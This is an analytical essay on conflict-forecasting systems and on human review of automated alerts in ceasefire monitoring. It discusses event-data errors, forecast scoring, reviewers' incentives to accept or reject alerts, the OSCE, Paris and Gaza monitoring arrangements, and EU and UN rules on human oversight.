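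C never gave a warning, yet it scores almost as well as A. The problem gets worse as events become rarer. If one square in 1,000 has an outbreak, a forecast of 0% everywhere scores 0.001, which looks nearly perfect. Mittermaier and colleagues used other measures but had the same difficulty, because their models' scores differed only slightly from those of the benchmarks. Their simulations suggested that these small differences probably reflected large differences in quality.

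A reviewer should therefore ask for the forecast's scores on similar cases, such as countries with at least five years of peace, and compare them with a simple forecast's scores on those cases. For CAST, a reviewer can do part of this directly with ACLED's *CAST monthly results*, a data file that lists past forecasts and the number of events ACLED later recorded. If ACLED designed its forecast range to contain 95% of outcomes, but it contained only 80% in provinces like the one under review, the range is too narrow.

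### Event data and their errors

Forecasting systems learn from lists of violent events, and their developers check the forecasts against the same kind of list. At the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which supplies data to VIEWS and ConflictForecast, people read reports and record the date, place, parties and number of deaths. Other databases, such as ICEWS and POLECAT, use software to extract events from news text.

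Human coders can often recognise that two reports describe the same attack, or that an article is about the anniversary of a massacre and not a new one, but they are slower than software. UCDP's monthly data arrive up to a month late, so ConflictForecast can update its main model only after the 20th of each month. Software can process new articles within minutes, but it may count one attack several times if reports give different place names.

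Mittermaier and colleagues cite a 2015 evaluation that found recorded events reasonably accurate, with errors in location and death counts small enough for monthly forecasts at the 55 km scale. That finding covers only reported events. The share of violence that goes unreported is hard to determine and probably varies a lot between places. Machine coding needs its own test. At the EU workshop, researchers described using a language model to reclassify ACLED events for the study of conflict between states. Schvitz and colleagues call the early results promising but give no error rate. The researchers could estimate one with a blind second review of a few hundred reports.

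Neither method can recover an attack that never reached the news, and this can make a bad forecast look good. Suppose a province has 20 attacks a month and journalists report ten of them. The army then expels the journalists, and only two attacks a month become known. The database now records two, the forecast soon falls to about two, and the system seems accurate although there are still 20 attacks a month. A reviewer who checked the forecast against that database would find nothing wrong. Hospital admissions, interviews with displaced people or satellite images of burned villages would be a better check, because they don't depend on the same journalists.

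Errors can also enter when developers assign events to places. ConflictForecast leaves events out of its local forecasts when their location is too vague, so an attack "in the north of the country" does not raise the risk for any square. VIEWS combines all the events in a square, even when the square crosses a border. A reviewer in Nairobi who sees a high risk in a "Kenyan" square should therefore check whether the deaths behind it occurred in Somalia. Objections about location are some of the most useful a reviewer can make, because the developers can check and correct the data.

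### What UN bodies mean by "human in the loop"

UN texts on conflict forecasting often call for a "human in the loop", but the human's job varies. *Harnessing the potential of human-in-the-loop artificial intelligence for risk anticipation* (Oliva and McQuinn, 2023), written for the UN Development Programme (UNDP), places human expertise at the centre of both the design and the use of a system, with experts reviewing and validating its results. In its first example, Afghanistan specialists helped software map the Taliban's Twitter network, starting from 63 accounts, and corrected it as slogans and language changed. In the second, weapons experts helped train software to recognise and count weapons in photographs from Ukraine. Both examples concern things that had already happened, so the experts had no forecast to change.

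Aras and Westlake, in *Advancing early warning mechanisms*, describe a pilot by UNDP and the UN mission in Afghanistan that forecast economic and social vulnerability rather than violence. Experts first chose what the model should measure, such as aspects of the economy, the environment and public services, and software then trained 98 models, one for each indicator. Overall accuracy was 70% to 80%, depending on how large an error counted as accurate. Aras and Westlake do not describe experts adjusting the forecasts afterwards.

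The pilot is weak evidence that combining human judgement with machine learning makes such forecasts more accurate, though Liiv says in *Data for peace* that this work shows it does. A conventional method reportedly produced no meaningful results, largely because there were too few data and no past vulnerability ratings to train on, but the pilot did not compare the same system's accuracy with and without the experts. The experts may well have made the forecasts possible, but we can't tell how much accuracy they added.

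More recent UN texts put more weight on the power to object. United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower* (2026), by its rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, argues that people can't challenge a score they can't examine. Marwala recommends models that express their results as readable rules and mark cases where the evidence is unclear, which would help a reviewer find a bad assumption. But the claim about challenging scores goes too far, because a reviewer who knows how often similar scores were right can reject one without knowing how the model works.

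Marwala writes in *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance* (United Nations University, 2026) that a warning can stigmatise a country, shift resources or help justify an intervention, and calls for human oversight and clear responsibility. The UN System Staff College (UNSSC) reports from a 2026 panel that analysts may notice new tensions through local relationships before these appear in historical data.

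None of these texts describes a case in which an analyst changed a forecast of violence. Writing about the EU workshop, Schvitz and colleagues report that analysts with deep regional knowledge help refine predictions before policymakers see them, but they don't say whether the changes improved accuracy.

### Should analysts adjust the forecasts?

The best argument for adjusting a forecast is that an analyst may have information the model lacks. If an army commander defected yesterday, last month's data can't include it. The analyst may also know about a kind of conflict the model doesn't cover. ConflictForecast, for example, does not predict whether one country will invade another, so a reviewer could reasonably object if somebody cited its low score as evidence that a neighbour would not invade.

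An analyst who adjusts a forecast can easily count the same information twice. If newspapers have reported riots in the capital for weeks, the news topics in the model may already have raised the forecast. The analyst should check which months and sources the model used before raising it further because of the riots.

Analysts may also overreact to bad news. ConflictForecast offers indirect evidence of this, as it publishes one model that uses only news and another that also uses past violence. In tests of whether violence would rise or fall over three months, the news-only model correctly identified 82% of 1,345 escalations, compared with 71% for the combined model, a difference of about 150. However, the news-only model wrongly predicted a change in 48% of the 21,344 cases where violence stayed about the same, compared with 13% for the combined model, or about 7,500 more errors. An analyst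 who changed the forecast after every alarming headline might get similar results, though one who knew the country well might do better by recognising which clashes were routine.

The Brier score shows when an adjustment helps. If the true risk is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term does not depend on the forecast, so the forecast closer to the true risk has the better expected score. If an analyst raises a 20% forecast to 60%, the change helps only if the true risk is above 40%. Raising it to 30% helps whenever the true risk is above 25%.

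Random adjustments make forecasts less accurate even if they cancel out on average. Suppose a model correctly gives many places a 20% risk, and analysts raise half of the forecasts by 15 percentage points and lower the other half by the same amount. The average forecast is still 20%, but the expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18. Politics can cause larger errors in one direction, for example if an embassy lowers the figure for an allied government or an aid organisation raises it to attract funds.

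The research on other kinds of prediction described earlier gives the sceptics some support, since people who see a machine's predictions can still predict less accurately than the machine alone. Learning the right answers may help people improve, but conflict analysts may have to wait a year to see whether a 12-month forecast was right. However, few of these studies involved people with private information about a war, and having such information is the best reason to adjust a forecast.

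An early-warning team can test its analysts' changes to a model's forecasts by recording both figures, the date and the reason for each change. Suppose analysts raise the risk from 10% to 30% in 20 separate cases. If the model was right, about two outbreaks should follow, with about a 1% chance of six or more. If the analysts were right, about six should follow, with about a 4% chance of two or fewer. Three to five outbreaks would be weak evidence either way, so the team would need more cases. The written reasons would help it find out whether, for example, analysts tend to be right about defections but wrong about elections.

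### When should a forecast lead to action?

A reviewer can accept a forecast and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a mediation mission costs €2 million and, if an outbreak is coming, has a one in four chance of preventing €50 million in damage. The mission is worth its cost when

risk × 0.25 × €50 million > €2 million,

which means a risk above 16%. If the mediators are only half as likely to succeed, the threshold doubles to 32%, and a 20% forecast no longer justifies sending them. The calculation also leaves out deaths, which would lower the threshold, and any harm that the mission itself might cause, which would raise it.

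Schvitz and colleagues cite a study done with the International Monetary Fund that found $1 spent on preventing conflict can save up to $103. This is a good argument for acting on fairly low risks, but $103 is the best case, and an official would need an estimate for the particular country and preventive measure.

Publishing a threshold also has a drawback. GESDA notes that public predictions can reveal the level of risk at which an intervention becomes likely. An armed group that knew this level could try to keep its visible activity just below it.

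An analyst who thinks the threshold for sending mediators is too high may be tempted to raise a forecast from 12% to 20% so that they go. Sending them might be right for that country, but changing the forecast would distort the record that reviewers need to judge later forecasts. It would be better to leave the forecast at 12% and argue openly for a lower threshold, so that officials can see whether they disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

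## Who may refuse an alert, and what do mandates and laws require?

A reviewer may refuse an alert if the organisation's rules and software allow it. Whether the reviewer does so also depends on how much time and paperwork a refusal takes and how it could affect the reviewer's reputation. The nuclear-test analysts in Vienna, the hotline workers in Allegheny County and the clerks in Poland's employment offices all had formal permission to overrule their software. The analysts discarded almost 30% of automatic events and the hotline workers overruled about a third of the mandatory flags, but the Polish clerks changed fewer than one in a hundred results. Formal permission can't explain this difference, because all three groups had it. The three systems probably also differed in accuracy, which may explain some of the difference.

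### Why rejecting an alert is riskier than accepting it

The EDPS notes that people may leave a system's output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right. Suppose an alert reports shelling in a village at night, and the camera there is offline. If a reviewer rejects the alert and the attack was real, the mistake is theirs, and survivors, journalists and superiors will ask why they made it. A reviewer who accepts the alert when nothing happened can point to the system's report of an attack.

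Let *p* be the chance that the alert is true, *R* the blame for rejecting a true alert and *A* the blame for accepting a false one. A reviewer who cared only about avoiding blame would reject the alert when *pR* is less than (1 − *p*)*A*, which means when

*p* < *A*/(*A* + *R*).

If a reviewer is blamed ten times as much for rejecting an alert about a real attack as for passing on a false one, the reviewer rejects only alerts with less than a 9% chance of being true. On the quiet night in the earlier example, 16% of alerts were true, so this reviewer would accept a typical alert even though five out of six were false. The mission might want that alert rejected. If a false report does five times as much harm as a missing one, the mission should reject any alert with less than an 83% chance of being true.

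Having to justify a rejection in writing lowers the reviewer's cut-off further. If writing the justification is half as unpleasant as being blamed for a false alert, the cut-off drops from 9% to 4.5%. If the two are equally unpleasant, the reviewer gains nothing by rejecting even an alert they know is false.

The ratio of ten is hypothetical, and the real one would vary with the event. If a reviewer dismisses an alert about a real massacre, the mistake will probably come to light within days, but nobody may ever learn of a missed mortar round in an empty field. Fear of blame for dismissing an alert is therefore probably strongest when the alert is about a serious attack, which is also when a false alert can do the most damage. Reviewers may instead fear blame for accepting a false alert, for example when their mission has just had to retract an accusation.

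Employers also influence reviewers through what they reward. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals were no more likely to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff could have stopped wrong notices, but their performance targets rewarded the number issued, and many processed them without a proper review. A monitoring mission would create a similar incentive if it counted how many alerts each reviewer closed per shift and accepting an alert was quicker than rejecting it.

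### Why Polish clerks rarely changed the computer's decision

Poland's profiling software scored each job seeker on 24 questions. About a third of the unemployed were in the lowest of its three profiles, which excluded them from most programmes. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite 2015 ministry figures on how often the clerks, called client counsellors, changed a profile. 49.3% of them had done so at least once, but the changes affected only 0.58% of cases. A later paper by the same researchers gives the figure only as below 4%.

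The clerks had several reasons to leave a profile alone:

- They had to type a justification when they disagreed with the software, but not when they agreed.
- A message highlighted in green reminded them that the system registered every change, and the ministry could inspect those changes.
- They had very little time. One short-staffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which fills a seven- or eight-hour day. In 2015, 69% of interviews nationwide took four minutes or less.
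- The local managers who discouraged or banned changes feared scrutiny from higher authorities, according to the EDPS.

Most of these pressures came from the organisation rather than the clerks' own judgement. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same scheme, argues that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limitations, and it identifies four other influences: policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology. A course on automation bias might have helped the clerks recognise a wrong profile, but they would still have had to fill in the form and face a possible inspection.

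The pressure may also have varied between offices. In 2014 there was an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If every counsellor had profiled that many people and been equally willing to make changes, about three-quarters of counsellors would have changed at least one profile. The actual share was just under half, so a minority probably made most of the changes.

Nobody had an independent measure of the right profile, so the 0.58% figure does not show how many wrong profiles the clerks let through. The ministry had set the scoring to put 20% of people in the top profile, 60% in the middle and 20% in the bottom, without testing whether the profiles matched people's chances of finding work. In practice, the shares were 2%, 65% and 33%, according to HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), an article from a Berlin internet research institute.

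In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. They may not have thought its profiles were wrong, but their answer makes it hard to take the low rate of changes to the profiles as a sign of confidence in the tool. HIIG adds that many clerks treated the computer's answer as final, although its designers had meant it as advice.

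Some clerks influenced the profile without formally changing it. The questionnaire did not list homelessness as a reason someone might struggle to find work. Clerks told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that they chose the closest answer, looked for a related problem on the list, or made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. The ministry's count of changed profiles would miss much of this. Alert reviewers who thought rejecting an alert would cause them too much trouble could behave similarly, for example by relabelling "shelling" as "explosion of unknown origin" or leaving an alert open until the deadline passed. A log that recorded only rejections would not include these actions.

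Job seekers could not appeal against their profile. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government abandoned it a year later. The court ruled on whether the rules on personal data belonged in a statute or a minister's regulation, so it did not settle how much power a clerk needs to provide real oversight.

A ceasefire mission could avoid the one-sided paperwork by asking reviewers to pick a short reason from a list whether they accept or reject an alert, and by having supervisors check equal numbers of both. If choosing a reason takes ten seconds, 585 alerts a day would take about 98 minutes, or 9% of the three analysts' time in the earlier staffing example. The mission could also promise not to punish honest mistakes, although reviewers would probably not believe this until someone had made a serious mistake and kept their job.

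### What the OSCE mission gained and lost by not assigning blame

All OSCE states, including Russia and Ukraine, agreed to the monitoring mission in Ukraine and its mandate, according to *The Ukrainian crisis* by Sporrer and Apakan, who was the mission's chief monitor. The mission could report violations but not say who was responsible.

This limit probably helped the mission keep its access, because its unarmed monitors needed both sides to let them through. If its daily report had accused one side by name, that side could have closed its checkpoints. Russia could also object whenever the mandate came up for renewal.

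The limit also protected the people who reviewed the evidence. A camera operator in Kyiv had to decide whether a flash was an explosion, but didn't have to decide which army to accuse. It is easier to identify an explosion from video than to determine who caused it, and reviewers can admit a mistake more easily when they don't have to withdraw an accusation against a government.

As a result, violations had few consequences. Counting violations without saying who committed them puts little pressure on either side to stop. Verjee argues that the mission's inability to attribute violations, differing interpretations of its mandate and a failure to respond to violations all substantially weakened the monitoring. *Presence without Power* (Friedrich and Mackiewicz, 2025) treats the mandate as one of the mission's design flaws.

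Despite the limit, governments quoted the reports to accuse each other. If an operator confused east with west, the report could implicate the wrong army without naming it, and the mission would have had no formal finding to review or withdraw. For a mission with this kind of mandate, the reviewer's power to correct a detail may matter more than the power to reject an alert.

The mission stayed neutral but still had to close after eight years. It closed because Russia objected to extending the mandate on 31 March 2022, five weeks after launching its full-scale invasion (Wittkowsky, 2022, *Preparing for Future OSCE Missions*). We can't know whether a mission that named the responsible side would have deterred more violations or lost Russia's consent much sooner.

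Attribution also requires more evidence than detection. Suppose reviewers are 95% sure that a shell exploded, 90% sure that it was an attack if it did explode, and 80% sure which side fired it if it was an attack. The chance that the whole accusation is right is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 68%. A body told only that the alert was "verified" might assume that the 95% applied to all three claims. Reviewers should therefore be able to accept that a shell exploded and refuse the attribution.

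### Who would judge violations under the Paris Declaration?

Plans for a new ceasefire mechanism in Ukraine do include attribution. On 6 January 2026, Ukraine agreed on the Paris Declaration with members of the Coalition of the Willing, an informal group of countries that support Ukraine. According to Euromaidan Press' *Paris Declaration* (2026), the United States would lead a continuous system for verifying a ceasefire. Coalition members would sit on a special commission to address violations, assign responsibility and decide on remedies.

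The plan depended on a ceasefire, which Russia was refusing at the time. The American role was also uncertain. US envoys attended the meeting, but the US did not sign the document, according to *The Paris Declaration*, an analysis from Warsaw's Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW). OSW sees the missing signature as a reason to doubt the envoys' verbal assurances.

The commission would have the power that the OSCE mission lacked, but it would be less balanced. Russia had a vote in the OSCE and could dispute the mission's reports there, whereas under the Paris plan, Ukraine's supporters would judge alleged Russian violations. The provisions that OSW and Euromaidan Press list include no seat for Russia and no procedure for contesting a finding. They also don't specify who would own the sensors and data. Russia could easily dismiss even an accurate finding as the work of its opponents.

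Reviewers would also face unequal pressure. A member of the US-led team who rejected an alert about a real Russian attack would have to explain that decision to Ukraine and its allies, while one who wrongly rejected an alert about Ukrainian fire might face fewer complaints. Reviewers could also be pressed to reject alerts about Russian attacks. OSW reports that the declaration includes broad commitments to respond to a renewed Russian attack, ranging from sanctions to the use of military capabilities. A government that wanted to avoid responding might prefer its analysts to call an attack "unconfirmed". Separate rejection rates for alerts about each side would help reveal both problems.

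### What does "verified" mean in Gaza?

The Gaza ceasefire took effect in October 2025, and a monitoring mechanism began work in August 2026. Nickolay Mladenov represents the Board of Peace, which US President Donald Trump heads and set up to oversee the plan for Gaza. Mladenov promised that "every verified violation will be addressed". The Yeshiva World's *Gaza Monitoring* reports this promise, but not who verifies violations, who owns the sensors and data, whether software raises alerts, or how Israel or Hamas could contest a finding.

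The promise also leaves open what "addressed" means. The same article reports that US officials planned to give Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, political leeway before the October elections, while asking Israel to hold back on targeted killings. Senior Board officials reportedly believed Israel was largely keeping to the ceasefire. Palestinian reports described an Israeli drone strike in Beit Lahia that wounded two people. Reviewers might be able to confirm that the strike took place, but someone else would decide whether it broke the agreement and what should happen next.

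Two weeks later, Mladenov told the UN Security Council that continued Israeli strikes were preserving the conditions that had led to the Hamas attack of October 2023 (Anzalone, 2026, *Board of Peace Chief Blasts Israel For Ignoring Gaza Truce*). In November, the Board accused both Israel and Hamas of failing to meet their commitments (Cornwell, 2026, *Trump's Board of Peace faults Israel and Hamas for failure to end* the war). *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse* (Lee and Amiri, 2026) describes continuing Israeli strikes and Hamas military activity. Unlike the OSCE mission, the Board named those it held responsible, but naming them did not bring compliance.

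The table compares the three arrangements.

| | OSCE mission in Ukraine | Paris Declaration | Gaza mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Closed after Russia blocked its renewal in March 2022 | A plan in January 2026 that depended on a ceasefire | Began in August 2026; the Board warned in November that the ceasefire could collapse |
| Who verifies | The mission's monitors and analysts | A US-led system | Not specified at launch |
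| Who holds the sensors and data | The mission, with contractors and outside satellite agencies | Not specified in the published provisions | Not specified at launch |
| Who assigns responsibility | Nobody in the mission | A commission of Coalition members | The Board has publicly criticised both sides |
| How an accused party can object | Through its seat in the OSCE's Permanent Council | No procedure in the published provisions | No procedure announced at launch |

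A procedure for contesting findings would help the reviewers as well as the accused. If a government can submit its own radar records and ask for a blind second review, a wrong finding is less likely to stand, and the first reviewer is no longer the only safeguard.

Parties could abuse the procedure to delay every report. If one side contested 100 findings in a day and each second review took ten minutes, the reviews would take almost 17 hours, nearly all the time the three analysts have. The mission could limit formal challenges to findings that name a responsible party or trigger a penalty. It might also have to withhold evidence that would reveal where its sensors are. An independent expert could then examine that evidence for the accused party.

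### What EU law requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

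These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and delayed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). For uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and border control, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that date and says other high-risk rules will not apply until 2028.

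Even then, the rules will seldom cover conflict monitoring. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army's alert software for a demilitarised zone would normally be exempt. A civilian ceasefire mission's software might not be exempt, but Annex III does not list ceasefire monitoring as a high-risk use. Articles 14 and 26 would apply mainly if the same software also had a listed use, such as identifying people at an EU border.

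The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is already in force. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a law authorises the decision. An organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" at the end. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes the official guidelines, which say that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also have the authority and competence to change the decision.

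According to the Dutch paper, nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, likewise finds that neither law adequately addresses the quality of oversight or the place of human overseers in an organisation. An employer could give reviewers the authority that Article 26 of the AI Act requires and still make it risky for their careers to refuse an alert.

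SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts, and banks used its scores when deciding on loans. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 of the GDPR can therefore apply to the agency even when a bank makes the final choice.

The same reasoning is useful for monitoring, although the judgment concerns individuals, not states. If a ceasefire commission almost always adopts an alert's finding, the alert in effect determines the outcome, and the commission's review comes too late to count as a separate safeguard. The EDPS similarly recommends that when users rely heavily on a system's advice, organisations should treat the system as if it operated autonomously and provide effective oversight accordingly.

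*Automated regulatory compliance for AI systems in the security domain* (2026) summarises two other rulings. In *Ligue des droits humains*, which concerned software that checks airline passengers' data, the court required reliable, non-discriminatory criteria and human review for automated processing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it confirmed that people have a right to know the logic involved in an automated decision about them. These rulings don't give accused parties a comparable right to see how the mission reached a finding, but a ceasefire agreement could.

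Article 22 of the GDPR could apply if a monitoring system made decisions about individuals, for example by naming people for sanctions or refusing them passage through a checkpoint. An alert that a shell has landed is not a decision about an individual. International organisations may also have legal immunity from national authorities, which would make the GDPR hard to enforce against them. The EU has a separate data protection law for its own institutions, but it excludes missions under the common security and defence policy, such as the EU's monitoring mission in Georgia.

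### What UN rules add

In 2022, the UN system adopted ten principles for its own use of AI. Under these principles, humans should oversee AI systems and be able to override their decisions, and AI should not make life-and-death decisions. The UN also has guidance on human rights due diligence for digital technology, under which its bodies should identify and reduce the harm a technology could do to people's rights. A UN mission planning to use alert software could therefore ask beforehand who a false alert might harm and whether reviewers could stop it.

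These documents are internal policy. A UN mission should follow them, but a government it wrongly accused could not sue to enforce them. The OSCE is not part of the UN system, and the principles would not automatically apply to a US-led mechanism in Ukraine or to the Board of Peace. The Board reports to the Security Council, but that doesn't make it a UN body.

The UN General Assembly has taken up military AI separately. After a resolution in December 2024, the Secretary-General collected states' views in 2025, and the Assembly then called for informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. Such resolutions are generally recommendations, and this work would only marginally cover a civilian mission's alert software unless an army used the alerts to choose targets.

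| Rule | Does it bind a ceasefire mission? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Usually not, because of the military exclusion or because ceasefire monitoring is not a listed high-risk use |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only for some decisions about individuals, and immunity may prevent enforcement |
| UN principles on AI and due diligence guidance | UN missions should follow them as internal policy |
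| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | No, they are recommendations |

None of these rules would clearly have required the OSCE mission, the Paris commission or the Gaza mechanism to let a reviewer reject an alert about shelling. Any such requirement would have to come from the ceasefire agreement, the mission's mandate or its internal procedures.

### How detailed should a mission's rules be?

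Detailed rules can protect a reviewer who makes an unpopular decision. A ceasefire monitor with written criteria like those in Vienna could tell an angry official that one microphone is never enough to confirm an attack. Such a rule would also protect the accused party, which could object if the mission broke its own procedure.

But rules can also discourage reviewers from challenging alerts. The Polish requirement to justify every change probably made officials more accountable for overriding the computer, but they never had to account for accepting a bad result. Rules can also become outdated. If an agreement required two sensors to confirm an attack, and a software update caused both to make the same mistake, the mission might need the consent of two hostile governments to change the rule. Armed groups could exploit a published standard, for example by firing where only one sensor can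 detect the shot.

Negotiators may have little time or political support for this kind of detail, and an immediate ceasefire is worth more than a perfect review procedure in an unsigned agreement. But leaving all of these details unspecified also causes problems, as Verjee's criticism of the differing interpretations of the OSCE mandate suggests.

It would make sense to put the reviewer's powers in the agreement or mandate, where a commander or head of mission can't easily remove them. The text could say in a few sentences that trained reviewers can reject or correct any alert, that a rejected alert stays out of the official record unless a second reviewer reverses the decision, and that each party can contest a finding against it. Sensor requirements, alert thresholds and time limits could go in technical procedures that the mission can revise without renegotiating the ceasefire. The mission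 should notify the parties of major changes, because lowering an alert threshold could make violations appear to rise suddenly when nothing had changed on the ground.
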